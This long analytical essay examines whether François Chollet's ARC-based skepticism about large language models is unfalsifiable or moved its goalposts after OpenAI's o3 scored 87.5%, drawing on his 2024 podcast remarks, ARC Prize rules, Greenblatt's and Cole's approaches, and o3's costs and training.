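# The moving-goalposts objection to François Chollet's ARC-based skepticism about large language models

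## What Chollet claimed and what he said would change his mind

François Chollet is an AI researcher who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks. In 2019, while at Google, he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that measure how well a person or machine handles unfamiliar problems. He has since used the puzzles as evidence about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. He argues that LLMs mostly memorize and that making them bigger will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

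In the June 2024 podcast episode *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet whether a score of 80% on ARC would put LLMs on track for AGI. He answered that it would depend on how the model got the score. Six months later OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5%, and critics accused Chollet of moving the goalposts, meaning that he changed the standard of proof after a system had met it. Others call his view unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. *PotARCin* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate ARC solvers, describes the 2019 puzzle set as close to saturation. Whether the accusations are fair depends a good deal on what Chollet had committed himself to beforehand.

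### One puzzle, step by step

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, contains a toy example. Each number stands for a color, and the slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

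| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The first demonstration is consistent with filling the grid with 1s, but the second rules that out because its output consists of 4s. The position of the colored cell does not seem to matter, since it is at the top left in one demonstration and the bottom left in the other two, and the same thing happens each time. The remaining rule is to find the one colored cell and fill the grid with its color, so the answer is four 8s. Neither the color 8 nor a colored cell in the bottom-right corner appeared in the demonstrations, so a solver that had only memorized the three pairs would have no stored answer to use.

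Real tasks are harder. In one, a diagonal line has to bounce off a red obstacle. In another, the solver counts the objects and returns the most common one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced ARC with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors and about three demonstrations per task. The solver has three tries to build the whole output grid, including its height and width, and every cell must be correct. The original corpus had 1,000 tasks: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation, and 200 that Chollet kept private.

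The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, counting, geometry and simple physics that young children have. They require no language and no facts about the world. This restriction should make a comparison between a child and a machine fair.

### Skill and intelligence

Chollet built the puzzles around the 2019 paper's definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it did not know in advance. If two systems start with similar knowledge, get similar practice and face the same unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. A test score alone doesn't account for the knowledge or the practice. Chollet argued that a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" as much skill as the test rewards without learning how the system would handle something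 new.

His formal version separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces, a distinction people don't usually make in everyday talk. The system receives examples of a task and produces a program to handle further cases of it. During training, the system writes a program, receives its score, and revises it. During evaluation, only the last program is used, without further changes, and its average score over new cases is the skill. In the toy puzzle above, the skill program is the short procedure that paints the grid, and intelligence is a property of the system that came up with that procedure after seeing three examples.

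Chollet thought the distinction mattered because people and machines can come to play chess well in different ways. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for other tasks too, but a chess engine may owe its moves entirely to the intelligence of its programmers. He concluded that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task consists of acquiring skills across a broad range. He was replying to the writer Pamela McCorduck, who had complained that critics say "that's not thinking" each time a computer masters something. He had therefore addressed the moving-goalposts objection five years before Patel raised it with him.

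Two papers question Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts such skill acquisition as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Chollet would not object much, since he said he was not trying to give the one true definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more difficult problem, which is that a criterion so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at those puzzles. In 2019, Chollet had himself listed among ARC's weaknesses that nobody had yet shown that its scores predict performance on anything else.

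### Why he holds that LLMs fetch stored programs

Applied to LLMs, the distinction becomes a claim about how they work. In his October 2023 essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Chollet compared an LLM to a database that stores millions of small programs as well as facts. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" are the key that locates a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. The database is continuous, so a user can land between two stored entries and get a blend of them, which is how the model produces text that nobody has written before. Chollet offered this as one mental model among several.

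On the podcast, Chollet contrasted two kinds of reasoning (20:24). In the first, the solver recognizes the type of problem, retrieves a matching template from memory, puts in the new numbers and runs it. Chollet counts this as memorization, even if the exact question is new. In the second, which he calls program synthesis, the solver has no template and must build a new procedure out of known pieces. When Patel pointed out that models scored 95% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Chollet attributed the scores to the first kind. He also said that LLMs could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, when the shift was three or five, as in the usual examples on the internet, but failed when it was nine.

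Chollet's position was less absolute than the slogan "LLMs only memorize" suggests. He agreed that LLMs generalize to some degree, because a model of limited size has to compress what it stores (48:10), and that people rely on memorized patterns all the time. But he claimed that scaling up gives only "local" generalization, close to what the model has already seen. Patel countered that Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary. Chollet replied, "If you were right, LLMs would do really well on ARC puzzles" (25:58), and he argued the same way again at 38:01. By that reasoning, if failure on ARC is evidence that LLMs cannot synthesize programs, success must be some evidence that they can.

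### The prize and the disputed 85%

The episode appeared on 11 June 2024, the day Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize. The prize pool was a little over $1 million. The first team to reach 85% on the private tasks would get $500,000, and a further $100,000 would go to the year's best scores and best paper. Winners had to put their solutions in the public domain. Each entry could use one P100 graphics processor, an old and fairly weak chip, for up to 12 hours, or about seven minutes for each of the 100 test tasks.

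Entries also had no internet access, which ruled out commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude. ARC Prize (2024) explained in an update the next day that the ban on internet access reduced cheating and that the limit on computing kept contestants from replacing efficient learning with brute-force search. The main contest therefore left Patel's question about the biggest models unanswered. The organizers opened a second leaderboard that allowed commercial models, and they planned to check its scores against a new "semi-private" set of unpublished tasks.

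On the podcast, Knoop explained the 85% figure as the lower bound of the human average, and Chollet said that average people had "scored about 85" (12:10). Patel doubted that the test-takers resembled the median human, because they were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He later added that results from small samples often fail to replicate (1:10:33).

The 85% figure probably comes from *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021), in which 95 crowdworkers attempted ten puzzles each and had an average success rate of 83.8% within three attempts. But the study's 40 puzzles came from the easier training set and excluded any with an output grid larger than 15 by 15. ARC Prize admitted within a day that its launch material had wrongly presented 85% as average human performance on the public evaluation set, which the published research had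 never tested. It called the 85% target "somewhat arbitrary" but kept it.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) was the larger study that Patel had wished for. It tested 1,729 people across all 800 public tasks, again with three attempts per task. The average success rate was 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the evaluation tasks, though many participants dropped out, so the second figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 69%. The participants again came from Mechanical Turk, which leaves Patel's question about the median human open. But he was right to doubt the 80% he gave in his question as roughly the human average, since it was well above what participants scored on the evaluation tasks. Still, 790 of the 800 tasks were each solved by at least one participant, so hardly any were beyond human reach.

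### The exchange

Patel first asked whether Chollet would think LLMs were on track for AGI if the biggest model a year from now got 80% on ARC (1:42). Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" that this would happen, and that if it did, "you would also have to look at how this was achieved". He said a developer could train a model on millions or billions of puzzles similar to ARC, some of which would overlap with the test, and the model would still be using memorization. He acknowledged that this might work, since ARC was not a perfect benchmark.

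Patel then asked what GPT-5 would have to do to convince Chollet that it was on the path to AGI. Chollet's answer, at 2:59, begins, "This is what would make me change my mind about LLMs." He wanted "a critical mass of cases" in which a model is given a task that is truly novel relative to its training data and adapts on the fly. He would apply the same test to any AI technique. This is a real condition, though a loose one, and it does not mention ARC. He gave no number for a critical mass, and outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data to see what would be novel to it.

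Half an hour later, Chollet made a forecast that can be checked without ARC puzzles. Patel asked him to imagine that AI had automated nearly all remote jobs, including programming, within five years. Chollet rejected the premise and predicted that the number of software engineers would grow over those five years (33:25). He said nobody would need software engineers if LLMs could write software for problems they had never seen. Employment statistics will show in mid-2029 whether the forecast was right, but they will be a weaker test of the theory behind it, because cheaper software could raise the demand for engineers even if models did learn to adapt. Chollet also qualified his position at 43:45, where he agreed that memorization can automate almost anything that does not change.

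At 38:26 Patel returned to the first question. He asked whether we would be on track for AGI if, within a year, a model that handles both images and text scored 80% on ARC, "or whatever the average human would get".

"Quite possibly, yes," said Chollet.

Chollet had volunteered a condition at 2:59, and here he largely accepted Patel's, so it is wrong to say that he refused to name one. He did add a proviso, which he stated in two ways. He first said he would like to see the score from a model trained only on material related to core knowledge. No LLM could meet that requirement, since LLMs learn from a large part of the internet. After Patel objected that children do not start from nothing either, Chollet said that the training data should not be "explicitly trying to anticipate" what is in the test set (39:04). This second version, which can be called the provenance condition, is far weaker,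 because a model trained on the whole internet can meet it as long as its makers did not prepare it for the test.

Patel asked whether the point of ARC was that nobody could prepare for it. Chollet said this would be true if the benchmark were flawless, but that someone could write hundreds of thousands of ARC tasks by hand, use a computer to expand them into hundreds of millions, and score very highly through overlap with the test. He had raised the same concern in 2019, when he wrote that a good test should be "a game for which it is not possible to practice in advance".

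Near the end he said that a solution that did not brute-force the space of possible tasks would probably be "a huge milestone on the way to AGI", though not necessarily AGI in itself (1:24:19). The next day ARC Prize more bluntly called beating the benchmark "necessary, but not sufficient". Both statements predate o3 by half a year. Chollet had made a stronger claim in the 2019 paper, where he suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn, from a handful of demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally take human-level fluid intelligence, though he labeled this highly speculative.

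Patel also asked Chollet which methods would count and which would defeat the purpose of the test. Two of Patel's friends had just spent a night prompting Claude Opus and reported 25% on public tasks, partly by having the model write and run Python code. Chollet called adding a code interpreter "legitimate" and said he expected the winning approach to draw on LLMs (1:27:36). He considered it cheating to try to anticipate the test by generating millions of tasks and training on them. He accepted some fine-tuning, meaning extra training on ARC-like material, but said "surely you don't need tens of millions of tasks" (1:29:58). Under the 2019 rules, every test-taker could likewise use all 400 training tasks.

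Chollet did not say where he would draw the line between 400 training tasks and tens of millions. Jack Cole's system, the leading entry at the time, fell within that range, having trained on millions of generated tasks, yet Chollet praised it for retraining itself on each test puzzle.

Chollet suggested a way around contaminated data. The public ARC tasks are on GitHub, and LLMs train on GitHub, so a high score on those tasks proves little. A skeptic could instead write new puzzles that are obvious to humans and as original as possible, keep them private, and see how GPT-4 or GPT-5 did on them (1:19:32). That would be a small-scale test of the condition he had named at 2:59.

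At 1:31:52 Patel asked Knoop and Chollet whether they would change their views on AGI if someone got ARC working just by prompting an existing model on the public tasks. Neither answered the question. Knoop said the contest would continue until somebody published a reproducible open-source solution. Chollet said "Exactly" and talked about the value of sharing research.

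## Is the condition "it depends how" unfalsifiable?

Critics of Chollet's answer tend to combine three complaints. They say that his view is unfalsifiable, that he moves the goalposts, and that he protects his claim about LLMs by classing any successful system built around an LLM as something else. The charge of unfalsifiability depends on what his words allowed in June 2024, while the goalposts charge depends on what he said after o3. These two charges are also hard to reconcile, because moving the goalposts implies that a result met his original standard, and no result could meet an unfalsifiable one.

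"Unfalsifiable" is a paraphrase of what these critics said. Patel came closest to saying it on the podcast, when he complained that if models do deal with novelty, "then you just call it interpolation" (45:17). A commenter in the online debate that followed accused Chollet of trying to have it both ways, arguing that if ARC measures reasoning about new problems, a high score should count in favor of LLMs, and if it doesn't, their low scores never mattered.

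Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who ran his own ARC experiment that month, took nearly the opposite view. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), he praised Chollet and Knoop for making "strong and relatively specific claims" and thought his result contradicted some of them, so he must have considered those claims falsifiable.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the charge of unfalsifiability looks like this:

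1. Chollet treats the failure of LLMs on ARC as evidence that they cannot adapt to new problems.
2. Anyone who uses a test this way must be able to say what result on it would count against them.
3. Chollet accepts no score by itself and always asks how the system achieved it.
4. He can describe any way of achieving it as memorization.
5. Therefore no result on ARC could count against him.

Premise 1 is correct, since he argued from ARC in this way twice on the podcast.

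Premise 2 comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. That observation can include the circumstances in which a score was achieved. "A model with no ARC-like training scores 80%" describes a possible observation just as well as "a model scores 80%" does. Similarly, a teacher may ignore a perfect mark from a student who saw the exam questions in advance, and the exam is still a good one. So premise 2 is reasonable only if "result" includes how the result came about, and on that reading it doesn't count against Chollet's position.

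Premise 3 fits Chollet's first answer to Patel better than his later one, which was a qualified yes.

Only premise 4 remains, and the argument depends on it. If "memorization" is whatever Chollet says it is, no evidence can count against him, but some can if it has signs that other people can check. He had offered one such sign himself, the failure of LLMs on uncommon Caesar shifts. Anybody can run that test, and a model that handled every shift equally well would have counted against him.

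His later conduct also contradicts the conclusion, because he did accept a score as evidence. Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (reproduced in Willison, 2024). The next month he wrote that a system that passes ARC shows "something that isn't pure memorized skill" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A critic could answer that Chollet chose to concede, and that a more stubborn man could have used the same condition to concede nothing.

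### What a score is evidence of

Patel asked on the podcast why it should matter that LLMs have seen nearly everything, if that lets them do nearly everything (3:39). Chollet replied that nobody can train a model in advance on everything it will encounter, because the world keeps changing. He cares about an ARC score as a sign of how well the system would do on problems that nobody prepared it for. The same score is weaker evidence of this if the system was heavily prepared for ARC.

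An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 0.2 that a system adapts to new problems and 0.8 that it only memorizes. An adapting system scores 80% on ARC with probability 0.6. A memorizing system does so with probability 0.02 if it had no ARC-like training, and 0.5 if it trained on millions of ARC-like tasks. The system then scores 80%. To update the probability that it adapts, the observer uses Bayes' rule and divides the probability that it adapts and scores 80% (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12) by the total probability that it scores 80%.

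| Training on ARC-like tasks | Chance that a memorizing system reaches 80% | Calculation | New belief that the system adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.016) | 88% |
| Millions of tasks | 0.5 | 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.40) | 23% |
| Undisclosed, with even odds of either | 0.26 | 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.208) | 37% |

The same score raises the observer's belief that the system adapts from 20% to 88% in one case and barely changes it in another. The numbers are made up, and the split into two kinds of system is cruder than Chollet's view, which puts pattern matching and reasoning on a spectrum (35:49). But the example answers the complaint about having it both ways. If a system without ARC-like training scores below 80%, belief that it adapts drops from 20% to about 9%. So failure can count against LLMs, and success without such training can count for them, even though the test is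 nearly useless once somebody has trained for it.

### When the condition protects the claim

This assumes that someone can tell which row of the table applies, and that it isn't just Chollet deciding after the scores are in. He had not said how much ARC-like training was too much, so he could still decide once he knew the results. This is a problem even if he is honest, because a person with a public position on LLMs will find it easier to notice contamination in a result that goes against it.

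AI companies make this problem worse by rarely publishing their training data. This puts the observer in the last row, where a score of 80% raises belief only to 37%. Secret test tasks help less than one might expect, because they show that a model has not seen these particular puzzles but not whether its makers trained it on millions of similar ones. A lab that won't disclose its data is responsible for the ambiguity that results, but a skeptic who treats every undisclosed case as contaminated will never have to change their mind.

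Redescription is the most serious worry, and Chollet gave his critics a good example of it. When Patel pressed him a second time on Gemini 1.5 and the rare language, he said, "I would assume that it has simply mined" its vast training data for the required template (27:35). He named no template and suggested no way to check for one. He attributed an impressive case of apparent learning to memory because his theory required that explanation, as premise 4 describes.

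Patel also objected to the word "memorized" (41:56). When a child can solve any algebra problem, we say the child has learned algebra, and Patel asked why we should say that a model that can do the same has memorized it. Chollet replied that people memorize too. He said that someone who learns to add numbers is memorizing an algorithm, and that "what you learn in school is mostly memorization" (42:47).

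This clears Chollet of a double standard. But memorization in his sense includes most of what educated adults do at work, so "LLMs memorize" is a much weaker criticism than it sounds. The falsifiable claim is the narrower one about building new procedures for unfamiliar tasks. Patel's complaint does not refute that claim, but it is a good reason to state it without the word "memorization".

### Jack Cole's model

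Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who revised Popper's account, thought scientists were entitled to protect a central idea by adding conditions to it. He asked whether the amended theory predicted anything new, and whether any of those predictions came true. Besides predicting that LLMs will score badly, Chollet's view predicts that systems that do well on ARC should owe their success to some process that works on the puzzle in front of them, and should do badly without it. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that frontier models now exceed 96% on the 2019 puzzles. Two much lower scores from before o3 test the condition better, because people knew how those systems worked.

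Jack Cole's model had 240 million parameters, tiny by 2024 standards, and Patel cited its score of 35% as a sign that LLMs would soon saturate the benchmark. Chollet replied (13:25) that a five-year-old does well without the millions of practice tasks the model had needed, and that without fine-tuning the model on each test puzzle before it answers, "you get like 1-2%".

The comparison is informative because the generated tasks were the same with and without the fine-tuning. If stored solutions alone had produced the 35%, the frozen model should have produced most of it too. Chollet gave the 1–2% figure from memory in conversation, but the contest results later that year support the same conclusion. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no entry in which a frozen model wrote out the answer grid directly scored above 11%, while Cole's team went from 33% to 55.5%.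 These are the organizers' figures, and the entries differed in more than fine-tuning.

Whether the fine-tuning amounts to adaptation is less clear. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, Ouellette (2025) compared this method with neural program synthesis in a controlled experiment on tasks unlike those in training. He concluded that test-time fine-tuning succeeds on ARC mainly by drawing out knowledge that the model already has but otherwise fails to use. On that reading, Cole's method is closer to searching the memory better than to building something new. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* takes the more generous view that training on individual puzzles makes efficient reasoning on new tasks possible. Ouellette's conclusion deserves more weight here because he designed his experiment to separate the two explanations.

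Cole's system fails the provenance condition and arguably meets the requirement to adapt on the fly. Chollet praised it anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he dismisses every success. But he never said which requirement takes priority when the two conflict.

### Greenblatt's programs

Greenblatt used an off-the-shelf commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no extra training. He showed it each puzzle as an image and in several text formats, together with handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning, and asked it to write a Python program that carried out the hidden rule. The procedure had four steps:

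1. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs for each puzzle.
2. Greenblatt's software ran them on the demonstrations and picked the 12 most promising.
3. GPT-4o saw what these programs had actually produced and wrote about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. The software kept the programs that got every demonstration right, ran them on the test grid, and submitted the three most common answers.

The corrections alone raised his score on public evaluation tasks from 37% to 50%. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, and he estimated that reaching 70% would take around two million programs per puzzle.

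| Method | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | Public evaluation | 9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | Semi-private | 5% |
| Greenblatt, about 8,000 programs | 100 held-out training tasks (easier) | 72% |
| Greenblatt, about 8,000 programs | 100 public evaluation tasks | 50% |
| Greenblatt, leaderboard entry | Public evaluation | 42% |
| Greenblatt, leaderboard entry | Semi-private | 43% |

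The direct-prompting and leaderboard scores come from Chollet and colleagues, and ARC Prize attributes the 43% to a smaller run with 2,048 programs per task. GPT-4o had probably seen the public tasks in training, but the near-equal scores of 42% and 43% make leaked answers an unlikely explanation, so the system does fairly well on the provenance condition. However, Greenblatt put a good deal of his own understanding of ARC into the prompts and text formats. The provenance condition does not cover that kind of help because it concerns only training data, but Chollet's old point about chess engines and their programmers does.

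Greenblatt argued that, given his result, people must give up one of three claims: that scoring 50% takes at least a little learning on each puzzle, that picking from some 6,000 programs is not itself learning, or that LLMs never learn while they run. He rejected the third. Six thousand random Python programs would be useless, he pointed out, so GPT-4o must have got close to the right rule from the demonstrations before any checking began.

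Chollet replied, according to a commenter under the post, that an LLM plus a code interpreter is "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines a neural network with explicit rules or programs. He said that writing many programs, running them and keeping those that work is program synthesis, with the LLM supplying the intuition about where to look. The record favors him against the charge of relabeling in this instance, because he had said on the podcast, before Greenblatt published, that program search was the approach working well on ARC, and he had approved of code interpreters. The jump from 5% to 43% also fits his account, since most of the score disappears when the model has to answer directly. But Greenblatt's point about random programs still holds. A model that gets within a few thousand guesses of an unfamiliar rule is doing more than "program fetching", the phrase Chollet had used on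 the podcast (16:14).

The commenters then argued about what Chollet had predicted. One objected that if a Python interpreter is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the claim that AI needs neurosymbolic methods has little interesting content. Another answered that the claim would still be false if an LLM received the puzzles as prompts, returned the solutions as output and scored highly. That is the kind of observation Popper said a scientific theory must forbid, and a defender of Chollet described it six months before o3. A third commenter anticipated a problem, suggesting that developers could train an LLM on records of such searches until it did the whole search in text, without running a program.

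Egg Syntax, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety, split the disagreement into separate forecasts in the June 2024 post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*. Egg Syntax gave a 10% chance that LLMs on their own would reach 85% on the open leaderboard before hybrids like Greenblatt's did, and a 60% chance that the next generation of models would reach that score with Python and a simple loop, within 10,000 calls per problem. These forecasts leave Chollet much less room to choose his interpretation afterwards, but someone still has to decide whether a model that searches through its own written reasoning counts as an LLM on its own.

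## Did Chollet change the standard after o3?

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced the test results of o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Chollet gave the details the same day in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The test used 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. OpenAI asked for o3 to be tested at two settings, with either 6 or 1,024 attempts ("samples") per task. The larger setting used about 172 times as much computing.

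| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $167 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

The costs are estimates because OpenAI was not yet selling the model, and ARC Prize has revised them twice. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, used the original figures of $20 and $3,460 per semi-private task. In spring 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, which raised the larger figure to perhaps $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. In December 2025 it switched to the o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens, which gives most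 of the figures in the table. ARC Prize seems to have overlooked the $167 figure, which would be about $22 at that price. A human solver cost ARC Prize roughly $5 per task.

### The conditions of June 2024

| Condition from the podcast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 80%, or the human average | 87.5% with 1,024 samples, 75.7% with 6 | Met at the larger setting |
| Within a year | About six months | Met |
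| Training on core knowledge only | o3 learned from far more than that | Missed, as by every LLM |
| No training that tries to anticipate the test | 300 public ARC tasks, other details undisclosed | Undecidable, though Chollet raised no objection |
| Adaptation to truly novel tasks | High scores on unpublished puzzles | Met, in Chollet's own judgment |
| A critical mass of such cases | One kind of puzzle | Undecidable, since he gave no number |
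| Efficient learning of new skills | About 57 million tokens per task at the larger setting | Missed |

The two semi-private scores fall on either side of Patel's 80%. The cheaper setting scored 75.7%, but with only 100 tasks the margin of error is about eight points, so even that score did not clearly fall short. Both scores also beat the 64.2% that people averaged on the public evaluation tasks in the study by LeGris and colleagues. If o3 counts as an LLM, Chollet was wrong to doubt that one would reach 80% within a year.

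### Three hundred practice tasks

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set (300 tasks) and gave no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, and Chollet acknowledged that he could not tell how much the training had helped.

In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected that people do not need hundreds of examples to solve ARC puzzles. He also thought OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had confused viewers of the broadcast by saying the company had not targeted the test. Marcus quoted Thom Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped that a system close to AGI would not need training for a particular task. But Marcus acknowledged that such training was not uncommon in the field.

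OpenAI employees replied that they had not fine-tuned the finished model on ARC and that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data. Chollet said the public training set was meant for adapting models to ARC. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated artificial ARC tasks to raise the score.

This did not satisfy everyone in *o3*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. One commenter thought 75% looked like a deliberate split, with the remaining quarter held back to check progress. They suspected that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and receives a reward for success. If so, 300 tasks could have provided a lot of practice. The employees' denial does not rule this out, because the practice could have been part of o3's main training.

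Still, 300 tasks is much closer to the 400 that Chollet allowed every test-taker in 2019 than to the tens of millions he called unnecessary on the podcast. Using the public training set does not by itself breach the provenance condition. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the company did anything else to anticipate the test. Chollet could easily have used this uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss the score, but he did not.

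A later test nearly supplied the missing comparison. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model called o3 and confirmed that it was not the December model. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on ARC, though the model had probably seen some of the public material. It scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned too few answers for a reliable score.

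The difference between 75.7% and 53% doesn't isolate the effect of training on the 300 ARC tasks, because the released o3 also had less computing available at test time, handled images as well as text, and had extra training as a chat product. Still, 53% is about ten times what GPT-4o scored when Chollet and colleagues prompted it directly, so most of that improvement evidently did not require direct training on ARC.

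The April result also makes it less clear whether the deadline was met. Patel had asked about "the biggest model we have in a year", and if that means a model the public can use, the December result does not count. In April 2025, the released o3 at medium reasoning effort was the strongest public model that ARC Prize had tested.

### What Chollet conceded

In his post for ARC Prize, Chollet called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". He described it as able to adapt to tasks it had never encountered. In June, he had said that something very close to this would change his mind about LLMs. He complained about o3's cost but expected it to fall quickly.

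Chollet also wrote that he did not think o3 was AGI. It still failed some very easy puzzles, including about 9% of the public evaluation tasks at the larger setting, and he expected it to do badly on the next version of ARC. Critics who say he moved the goalposts usually have this passage in mind. The day after the announcement, someone in an online discussion claimed that Chollet had promised about a year earlier to call any system scoring above 75% an AGI.

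Chollet made no such promise on the podcast. He had told Patel that even a legitimate solution to ARC would not necessarily be AGI, so he was consistent when he later refused to call o3 AGI. ARC Prize is partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because people naturally expect a benchmark called ARC-AGI to detect AGI.

In January 2025, Pfister and Jud of Lab42, the Swiss institute that hosted the ARC contests of 2022 and 2023, argued that o3's score came from stored knowledge and computing power, not from intelligence. A skeptic who wanted to concede nothing could have used their argument. They argued that every ARC rule combines operations from a small, finite set, and that the solver can check a candidate rule against the demonstrations before answering. With enough computing power, it can therefore try huge numbers of combinations until one fits. Most problems outside ARC don't allow this.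 Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a bad guess while driving can be fatal.

Their point about coffee machines and cars is a good reason not to infer AGI from an ARC score. Their account of o3 is weaker, because it relies on Chollet's guess about how the model worked and fits the cheaper setting badly. In that setting, o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per task, while Greenblatt's method had needed about 8,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50% on public tasks. Six attempts are hardly "massive trialling", although each ran to around 56,000 tokens and could have included plenty of trial and error.

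### Was o3 still an LLM?

Chollet praised o3, but his explanation of it left his view of LLMs unchanged. In his post for ARC Prize, he repeated his claim that LLMs fetch stored programs and cannot build new ones, then wrote that "the o series of models fixes that".

Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, the written reasoning steps that lead to an answer, and used a second model to identify the promising ones. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which searches a tree of possible moves. On this account, each chain of thought is a program written in ordinary language. He said o3 differed from the program search he had recommended before in that it could not run its programs to see whether they worked and, he believed, depended on chains of thought from human experts.

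One commenter on another forum, who had found Chollet's case against LLMs persuasive, was unimpressed. The commenter wrote that Chollet had presented o3 as fundamentally different from earlier LLM-based systems instead of admitting he was wrong, but that either response implied the same thing about how important o3 was.

Most of the available evidence is against Chollet's guess about the search. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described the o models as still "just" LLMs with reinforcement learning added. In *o3*, a commenter who had at first described a branching search posted a correction, citing rumors that the model had written about a thousand separate chains of thought for each task and submitted the most common answer. *(Voiceover) OpenAI's o3*, an episode from the AI research newsletter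 Interconnects, has a chapter on the model's design with the hint "still no tree search".

The token counts support the same conclusion. On the semi-private tasks, an average attempt took about 56,000 tokens at both settings. On the public tasks, the average fell from about 46,000 at the smaller setting to 23,000 at the larger one. The extra computing therefore went into more attempts rather than longer ones, as one would expect if o3 worked on each task many times and then took a vote.

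Chollet could fairly reply that a single chain of thought is also a kind of search, since it can involve trying an idea, rejecting it and going back. But that is a much looser claim than saying o3 searches a tree with a separate judge. He was also wrong, or at least incomplete, about the human experts, because reinforcement learning lets a model improve by pursuing well-defined goals. He had labeled his account of the mechanism as speculation, but by the end of the post he stated as fact that o3 had fixed the LLM paradigm's "fundamental limitation" through program search.

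Patel's friends had come closer to predicting o3. Patel said on the podcast that they expected labs to add reinforcement learning that encouraged a model to continue lines of reasoning that turned out correct (54:18). They thought this was fairly straightforward and would happen within a couple of years. Chollet replied that it was an empirical question, but his intuition was that this was "the very hard and unobvious part" (55:37). McAleese's description of o3 closely matches the friends' prediction.

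The friends had also agreed with Chollet that scaling up alone would not be enough, so he cannot count that against them. They disagreed about how hard the missing part would be and what it would look like. Chollet expected the outer structure to be a program search system that used deep learning for intuition. By the best available account, o3 was an LLM that had learned to reason for longer.

In December Chollet also wrote that o3's gains over the GPT models proved that "architecture is everything". If he meant the design of the neural network, nothing OpenAI has disclosed supports this. Scale also mattered. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* infers from a graph OpenAI showed at the release that the final o3's reasoning training used ten times as much computing as that of its predecessor, o1. Chollet was more justified in saying that nobody could have got these results by putting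 more computing into GPT-4.

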